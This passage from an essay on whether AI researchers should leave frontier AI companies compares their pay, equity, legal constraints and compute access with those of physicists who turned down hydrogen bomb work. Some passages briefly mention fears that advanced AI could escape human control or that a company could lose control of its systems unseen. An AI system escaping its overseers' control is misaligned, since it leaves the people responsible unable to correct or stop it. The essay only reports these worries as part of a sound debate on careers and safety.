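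The average covers lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers, so a mid-career researcher probably gets more. Anthropic's pay is not unusual. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. At the extreme, Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year.

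These costs understate what early employees made, because accountants generally value stock awards at the grant date and ignore later rises in the share price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options (rights to buy a share at a fixed price), at an average price of $2.91, and other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. At the listing price of $83, the whole pool was worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Subtracting the roughly $5 billion that staff must pay to use their options reduces the average to about $43 million before tax.

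The average is misleading, because a few hundred early employees hold much of the pool. Cameron cites a model-based estimate that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million. If so, the typical employee had about $10 million, some of it not yet earned. Nine days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78, and the shares closed their first day at $97.17. The average holding was worth about $37 million at $70 a share and $51 million at the first close.

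### A worked example

A researcher about ten years past her doctorate with an offer from a company that pays like Anthropic could instead become a professor at a leading American university or join Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Established computer scientists at the best public universities, which disclose salaries, commonly earn between $200,000 and $350,000. If she earned $250,000 as a professor, benefits and payroll taxes would add about $70,000. The institute has advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000. A post at £110,000 would cost the government around £140,000 with pension and taxes, or roughly $185,000.

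| Post | Yearly cost to the employer | Company package as a multiple | Company package without stock, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | $1.28 million | | |
| Professor | $320,000 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| AI Security Institute | $185,000 | 6.9 | 2.4 |

The pay gap between the company and a professorship therefore comes almost entirely from the stock. Without it, the company pays about 1.4 times as much as the university, close to the 1.25 times that industry paid physicists with doctorates in 1951. A researcher who thought the shares would collapse could see taking the university post as only a modest sacrifice.

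So far that opinion would have been costly. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and the listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Stock worth $1 million in September 2025 would have been worth about $8 million at the listing, before allowing for new shares issued in between, or more than thirty years of the professor's salary. But someone weighing an offer today cannot count on another eightfold rise, so the yearly cost is a fairer measure of what she would give up.

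### How equity ties people to a company

Employees earn their equity by staying, a process called vesting that commonly takes four years. On that schedule, someone with a $4 million grant who leaves after one year keeps about $1 million and loses the rest.

Most technology companies used to have a "cliff", an initial period, usually a year, in which no equity vested. The researcher Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's cliff was six months when he resigned in September 2026. He had worked there for four months. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in 2025 and then abolished it, according to the Wall Street Journal. Companies made these changes to attract recruits, but the changes can also reduce the pay that new employees with doubts lose by leaving.

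Most of Anthropic's staff would still have given up a lot of stock by leaving when the company listed. It had about five times as many employees in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, so roughly four in five had joined in the previous 21 months. On a four-year vesting schedule, less than half of those employees' first stock grants would have vested.

Vested shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash, so companies organise sales to investors. According to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), about 600 OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Employees could sell only shares they had held for at least two years. By June 2026, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion through such sales, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity*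 (2026).

A listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, though not all at once. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 results.

Equity also gives employees a financial stake in what some of them fear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, the core of the business plan. On that reading, an employee's shares would be worth most if the plan succeeded. Coxon presented his own loss as a reason to believe him, telling Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still held shares in OpenAI.

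### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested. The company gave them an agreement that barred them from criticising it or revealing that the agreement existed. If they did not sign within a set period, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel that equity. The company could also exclude them from the share sales that were the only practical way to turn the equity into cash.

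Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. He told reporters that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put it at roughly $1.7 million. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and were signed by senior executives, including Altman.

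OpenAI dropped the provision within days and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Anthropic admitted that summer that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred large AI developers from retaliating against staff who manage critical risks if they report a catastrophic danger. The law does not protect everyone, and ordinary confidentiality terms still apply. People who leave a publicly listed company can also sell their shares on the open market, without needing an invitation from their old employer.

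The episode is the closest AI equivalent to the withdrawal of a security clearance, since it discouraged dissent by putting at risk something a person already had. It was much weaker, though. It worked mainly through secrecy and lasted only a few days once the terms were public.

### Non-competes, notice and visas

California law makes almost all non-compete clauses void, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign and immediately join a rival. Other states' rules vary. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationally in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule and the commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025.

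British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some departing staff to six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers to a year, while continuing to pay them. The British government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 and consulted on new options in late 2025. Notice periods are also longer in Britain, often three months for senior staff, whereas American employees can usually leave immediately.

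Noncompete clauses mostly hinder people who want to move to a competitor. Universities and safety institutes do not normally count as competitors, so a researcher who objects to superintelligence is less restricted than one who wants a better offer. Paid leave provides some income after a resignation, but a year away is a long time in a field that changes this fast.

Visas are a more serious constraint for foreign researchers. A worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Universities can sponsor people outside the annual H-1B lottery, which makes them a convenient place to move. It is much harder to take six months to think or to write independently. Britain's Skilled Worker visa also depends on a sponsoring employer, but its Global Talent visa does not, and many accomplished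 AI researchers could qualify for it.

### Where a researcher could go instead

Turning down a frontier AI company does not always mean turning down superintelligence.

| Alternative | Money or size | Would the researcher still be building toward superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| University | Many departments, mostly with small research groups | Usually not directly, though companies can use published results |
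| Public safety institute | The British institute has had about £66 million a year | No, although its tests can help companies improve their models |
| Non-profit evaluator | METR received about $17 million from one group of donors in 2024 | No |
| LawZero | Over $200 million from Canada and Germany | Partly, since it wants to build advanced AI to a safer design |
| Other industries, such as finance and medicine | Trading firms have advertised base salaries near $300,000, with bonuses on top | Mostly not |
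| New AI company | Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by 2025 | Often yes, and at Safe Superintelligence that is the stated aim |

METR is an independent group that measures what AI models can do and how safe they are. LawZero is a Montreal non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

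The best-paid alternative is probably a trading firm, which uses many of the same skills and can pay far more than a university, without requiring its staff to train ever more general models. The employers where a worried researcher could do most about the danger pay the least and have few vacancies. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about a fifth of Anthropic's present staff.

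### What became of people who left

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence that made him much better known than he had been at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on policy until October 2024, founded a non-profit to promote independent audits of AI companies.

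Others who left stayed in the industry. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. He gave up little pay or equipment by leaving, but he was judging which company should build superintelligence and did not decline the work itself.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says he made the move because the public cannot see what happens inside the companies, and a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing.

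Coxon is the clearest case of someone who declined the work itself. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026. In his statement, which Revkin reproduces in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He said he had left the industry altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Only a handful of organisations do pretraining at full scale, so he could hardly have continued in his speciality elsewhere, whereas Benton could continue his kind of work at METR.

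David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Demand for people with his experience is growing outside the companies, because evaluators and regulators need staff who know how such reports are produced.

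None of these people seems to have become unemployable, and Coxon's former colleagues defended him in public. But these are only the people who made announcements. A researcher who quietly turned down a recruiter leaves no record, just like the physicist who ignored a letter from Los Alamos.

### Bengio's appeal and the people who stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer under the headline "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that he had played down warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. He mainly argued that the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main aim of getting the next model out more easily. He rejected the claim that each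 company must win because its rivals would be worse.

Bengio conceded that insiders had real reasons to stay, above all their far greater access to information and resources. He was also recruiting, since he wrote in the same letter that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and "people like you". His recruiting does not weaken his argument about the companies, but his confidence that LawZero's approach will work needs separate support.

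People inside the companies had answered much of this a month earlier, in their replies to Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports both replies. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

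Most of the disagreement is about what one person's departure would do. The people who stay think someone less careful would replace them. Benton describes former colleagues as trapped between that outcome and the risk of taking part in enormous harm. The hydrogen bomb program gives their argument some support, because Los Alamos filled its posts with younger physicists when the famous ones stayed away. But the argument is weaker for the few people whose skills are scarce, and it fails if enough employees leave together, because the companies could not replace them all.

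Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved in the opposite direction from Benton. After years of studying the risk that advanced AI would escape human control, he left a large philanthropic funder to help design the character of Claude, and he explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Someone who wants to influence how a particular model behaves can find no equivalent job outside the company that trains it.

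Researchers who stay can also dissent. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, Nolan reports. Company chiefs called for a slowdown after Coxon resigned, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*. Like the twelve physicists of February 1950, the employees objected to how the work was proceeding but did not promise to stop doing it.

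Some people stay for the pay. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) recalls talking at a party with a senior employee of an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Asked why they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This is one anonymous anecdote, and Nielsen called the conversation an unusually stark version of several he had had. Nobody knows how many of those who cite the AI race as their reason for staying would leave if the pay were ordinary.

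### Are these researchers too rich to be trapped?

AI researchers would give up much more than the physicists did, but their outside options are no worse when judged by what they provide. The professor in the example would earn $250,000 a year. An employee with $10 million in vested shares could withdraw 3 per cent a year and have $300,000 before tax without working. Few physicists in 1950 had that kind of security, and many were supporting families on about $6,400 a year.

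The size of the loss still matters to people who have not yet made their money. Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's wellbeing. By that measure, a physicist who took a university post at $6,400 when industry offered $8,000 gave up about a third of a doubling. An AI researcher who accepts a quarter of the company package gives up two doublings, about six times as much, although she remains well paid by ordinary standards.

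For anyone who hopes researchers will refuse, the protection also goes to the wrong people, because those who can most easily afford to leave have already spent years building the systems. A new graduate with student debt and an employer-sponsored visa would give up the whole fortune with nothing saved. A young theoretical physicist, by contrast, could turn down Los Alamos at the start and expect a normal career.

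Thousands of Anthropic employees now have enough vested wealth to leave without any serious risk to their standard of living, so financial need no longer justifies staying. They would mainly give up colleagues, influence and the research itself, and their wealth could fund little research of that kind. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, so an employee who left with $10 million and spent all of it on compute would have about one eighty-thousandth as much.

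## Can leading AI research be done outside the frontier companies?

Researchers can do much good AI work outside the frontier companies, including a large part of the research on how models work and whether they are safe. But nobody can train models as capable as the companies' on public computers, which are hundreds of times smaller than the ones the companies use. Physicists who declined weapons work lost much less access to leading equipment, because universities had some of the best accelerators.

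### Who has the compute

Most AI researchers train and run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading conferences on language processing, also found that papers reporting more than 32 GPUs remained rare, though papers using only one GPU became less common. These counts are rough because only about 40 per cent of papers at two of the main conferences gave both the type and the number of chips.

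Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers had at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents (the H100 is a standard AI chip). The table compares those estimates with public machines whose chips are roughly as fast as the H100.

| User or machine | H100-class chips |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
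| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | 5,448 |
| Federally supported machines in the US national pilot, combined | 1,360 |

The company figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. They also include chips that answer customers' requests, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, though the other half would still equal about 160 Isambards. Epoch AI has found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and a smaller part for the final training of models. A company researcher can therefore try many more ideas than a professor can, in addition to having the chance to work on a famous model.

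Companies also produce nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that Epoch AI maintains. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, companies and universities jointly made five, and other organisations made the remaining two. No government laboratory appears among the twenty most productive organisations.

A model can qualify for Epoch AI's list of notable systems by costing more than a million dollars to train or by having over a million monthly users, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Because the list partly measures money, it is a good guide to who builds large systems but not to who has the best ideas. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, trained a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers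 a model adjusts as it learns) than SpaceXAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that the smaller model matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

### From application to machine time

Governments lend researchers time on public supercomputers. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how an application worked in January 2026:

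1. The researcher wrote a proposal of under three pages, with a scientific goal, a calculation of the machine time needed and an account of the team's experience.
2. At least two reviewers assessed it, in rounds about a month apart.
3. A committee with a representative of every computing provider matched the project to a machine, and could reduce the request.
4. The researcher heard within three months and got onto the machine one to three weeks later.
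5. The team had 12 months to use its allocation and had to make the results openly available.

Researchers who needed a short trial first could get one within two weeks. The pilot's priorities included making AI more interpretable and secure, so safety research was eligible. But applicants needed an eligible organisation in the United States, so somebody who had just resigned from a company would have had to find a new employer first. Anthropic and OpenAI contributed access to their models, while Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused the cloud computing they supplied.

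In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run a permanent version of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The centre will receive $35 million. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call, this money covers up to five years of operations and coordination and cannot pay for research or new machines. When the call came out in 2025, FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million* reported that Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale programme.

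Britain's AI Research Resource offers more computing time per project. Its smallest award, up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, suits a trial. The largest awards, described in the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), provide between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. Applications closed on 17 July, and projects could start from 24 August. Each applicant had to review up to five rival proposals or have their own rejected. Officials then sorted proposals into three tiers and used a partial lottery to choose among strong ones. Academic project leaders had to be lecturers or above. The listed priorities were AI for scientific discovery and scientific fields such as fusion and medicine, but not AI safety.

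The European Union runs "AI factories", support centres built around its public supercomputers. Scientists can apply at any time, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) promises computing time within a month of the next cut-off date. Cut-off dates fall about every two months in 2026. Technical staff and outside experts review each proposal, and awards last six months. Small companies can use a faster route, listed in LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, which offers up to 50,000 GPU hours with approval in four working days.

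Besides computing time, a research group needs grants to pay students and staff, and American grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year, but its new grants fell by about 20 per cent and its success rate dropped from 26 to 19 per cent. In a survey by Ithaka S+R (2026) of researchers in many disciplines, 8 per cent had a federal grant cancelled in 2025. Some funding is growing, and in March 2026 the Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for AI in science. The first deadline came about six weeks later, which favoured universities with large teams already in place.

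Competition for grants may not be much worse for AI researchers today than it was for the physicists. In 1948 the ONR could fund only a third of the worthwhile proposals it was receiving, and NSF's 19 per cent success rate includes weak proposals. The grants differ more in what they provide than in how hard they are to win.

### One award against one training run

Suppose a British university group won the largest award in the 2026 call, 1.4 million GPU hours. That is about 160 chips running day and night for a year. The amount of training it buys depends on the speed of the chips and how much of that speed the group can use in practice. An estimate posted under *My picture of the present in AI*, an article on the forum LessWrong, assumes that an H100 does 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40 per cent of that. On the same assumptions, the group's award gives:

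1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

By the same estimate, training Anthropic's Mythos, a leading model of 2026, took about 10²⁷ operations, or 250 times as many. All 8 million hours in the British call would supply about 2 per cent of that.

The award would still cover about 13 training runs the size of GPT-3, the most impressive language model of 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the 250-fold gap is about three and a half years of growth. A model trained with the award would be better than the frontier models of 2022, because training methods and data have improved since then. But the group would have to use the whole year's compute on that one run, leaving none for experiments to find out which methods work.

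### Research that needs little compute

Much AI research does not involve training large models. A theorist who studies what a training method can guarantee needs little compute. Evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how it behaves, mainly requires access to the model. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, but others publish theirs.

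Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the closed models at cyber tasks. Outsiders can therefore study a system that is, at least at those tasks, about as capable as the best models were half a year earlier.

Small groups still have trouble running very large open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, while four H100 chips hold 320 gigabytes between them. Smaller models fit on a single chip. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared machines and lets researchers inspect and change their internal calculations remotely. Outsiders usually cannot see how a model was made, since developers withheld the training code for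 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count.

Compute may matter less to a researcher's reputation than these gaps suggest. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that papers using more GPUs were not reliably more influential. In an older survey of more than 400 AI researchers by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, respondents cited talent more often than compute as the limit on their projects.

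Neither result settles the question. People choose projects that fit their resources, so a researcher with four GPUs may feel unconstrained because she stopped considering larger projects long ago. Conference papers also leave out most of the discoveries that companies keep to themselves. An outsider can become a leading figure in theory, interpretability or evaluation without knowing whether a company has already solved the problem she is working on. In the 1950s, secrecy mainly hurt physicists who accepted weapons work, since they could not publish it. Researchers at AI companies also leave much of their work unpublished, but working on a famous model still brings them recognition.

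### Does outside research also help to build superintelligence?

The physicist who measured mesons at Cornell had first-rate equipment, and his results did nothing to make a hydrogen bomb easier to build. In AI, however, the most advanced experiments largely consist of training more capable models. A researcher who objects to superintelligence itself would therefore be doing the work she had declined if she used the largest machines for their usual purpose.

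Modest academic work can also contribute. In 2022 Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, a faster way for models to process long texts, and companies soon adopted it. A published method that cuts training costs by a tenth also cuts them for the companies, which do by far the most training.

University physicists helped the bomb project mainly by training people who joined it. Academic AI researchers also train people who join companies, and they publish methods that those companies can use almost immediately.

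Some safety research makes models more capable as well as less dangerous, so choosing it is not a sure way to avoid advancing capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. They wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the current AI race.

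The risk varies with the kind of work:

| Research | What a small group needs | How it could help companies build stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of what training can guarantee | Little compute | Only if it suggests better training methods |
| Interpretability | An open-weight model and some GPUs | It could expose weaknesses that engineers then fix |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Access to the model | Engineers could use the tests as training targets |
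| Training models to follow instructions | An open-weight model and more GPUs | Directly, since obedient models are more useful |
| Ways to verify limits on AI development | Some chips and security expertise | Hardly at all |

An absolute ban on helping the companies would rule out almost everything except the last row. A more practical standard is whether the work does more to expose or restrain dangerous systems than to improve them. Developing tests for dangerous abilities often meets this standard, because regulators and the public can use the results. Work on training methods meets it less often. Nobody can measure the two effects precisely, so careful people could disagree about the same project.

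The nearest equivalent to meson physics may be the use of AI in other sciences. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team that used the public machines to train a model that recognises crop pests from pictures. Such a narrow model adds little to the race for superintelligence, and public funders are keen to pay for this kind of work. But the researchers who build it would gain more standing in agriculture than in AI, and anyone who loves the central problems of AI would have to give them up.

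### A public laboratory

Some people want governments to build an AI laboratory large enough to rival the companies, often called a "CERN for AI". CERN, the particle physics laboratory that Victor Weisskopf later ran, gave European physicists machines that no university could afford. Its founding convention of 1953 also barred military work and required it to publish its results, so physicists could use excellent equipment there without being drawn into weapons work.

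Supporters have begun to raise money for public AI, though not on the scale of the companies. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a non-profit backed by France, DeepMind and Salesforce has $400 million in commitments. On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, supported by the European Commission. *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (Le Fil IA, 2026) puts its resources at more than €1 billion and 100 million GPU hours a year. The GPU hours are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips matched the H100, a full year's allocation would provide a little under a third of the computing for one frontier training run.

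The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates in *Building CERN for AI* that a competitive laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The think tank's *EU needs a CERN moment* compares this with a third of the EU's seven-year research fund. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026 alone, so the laboratory's budget would be modest by company standards.

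The more serious objection is that the laboratory might build the same systems as the frontier companies. In its report, the Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to have "its own frontier AI models" as well as better ways to make them safe. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy adviser, proposes a global laboratory for civilian uses. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he writes that it would in time become "the leading player in developing advanced AI capabilities". Europe's largest recent award of public compute also went to model building. The EU asked for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and a private company had to lead the project, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*.

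Whether this defeats the idea depends on what a researcher objects to. Someone who objects to companies racing each other for profit might gladly work for a public laboratory that didn't rush. But a researcher opposed to superintelligence would object to that laboratory too, unless its charter ruled out building superintelligence, as CERN's ruled out military work.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on LessWrong, argues that without a pause in frontier development, a public laboratory would become one more developer, two or three generations behind. It cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals that use the CERN label for different things, from testing models to building them. The new European laboratory is small, which makes the prediction plausible. If the post is fully right, the fear that a public laboratory would be dangerous cannot be, because a laboratory that far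 behind would add little to the danger, though it also would not give researchers the best machines.

The European plan could avoid the dilemma if it looked for new kinds of AI instead of competing on size. Le Fil IA describes an open, non-profit laboratory that will study untried designs, including models of the physical world. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a public-private venture, due to open in the second quarter of 2027, that will work on frontier models to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. The two aims could conflict. A commentary in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, points out that CERN takes only public money so that private interests cannot steer it.

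Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has also said he would like a scientific collaboration as AI approaches human-level abilities. When an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would support a pause if every other big company agreed to one, he replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). That condition matters because a collaboration that replaced the race among companies would be much more like CERN than a laboratory that joined the race would be.

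### Comparisons with the atomic scientists

Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies deep learning, is one of several writers who have compared AI researchers with the physicists who built the bomb. In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, Cooper finds modern AI research uncomfortably similar to Joseph Rotblat's description of bomb work as an addiction that people justified afterwards. Cooper concludes that society steers scientists through money and, more subtly, prestige, and that it should honour those who refuse harmful work.

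The history of the hydrogen bomb supports the point about prestige, since many theorists stayed away from Los Alamos because they were excited by meson physics and quantum electrodynamics. Cooper's AI examples are less relevant here, since they include people who were not declining to build superintelligence. Ed Newton-Rex left a company over its use of copyrighted music, and Meredith Whittaker voiced Google employees' objections to a military drone project.

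Cooper also praises Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who helped to explain nuclear fission. She turned down the wartime bomb project, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Meitner's case is stronger than Cooper makes it, because she was a refugee in Stockholm with a poorly equipped post, and joining would have improved her working life. Bethe and Feynman did not need weapons work to improve theirs. Her refusal shows that a physicist could decline without a good alternative job, though one case is little evidence of how many others would.

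*The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scientists twice helped to start arms races by mistakenly believing that America was already in one. Physicists urged America to build the atomic bomb before Hitler did, but Germany decided against a full programme in 1942. In the late 1950s, analysts at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force, feared that the Soviet Union was building hundreds of long-range missiles, but by 1961 it had four. The post advises AI researchers to check that they are really in a race, to be wary of secrecy and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

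The hydrogen bomb is a partial counterexample, since Soviet physicists were already working on one when Truman decided to pursue it. Experts also had little power over that decision, since Truman overruled the General Advisory Committee. Still, checking whether there is a race is good advice, because many AI researchers say they stay because they fear a worse competitor.

The post also describes an attraction of the work besides pay and compute. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, remembered brilliant colleagues, blunt arguments and 70-hour weeks spent trying to save the world, and said he would have worked there for nothing. According to the post, the same atmosphere exists among people working on advanced AI. A researcher who feels this way would lose that feeling on leaving, and a university salary or a grant of GPU hours would not replace it.
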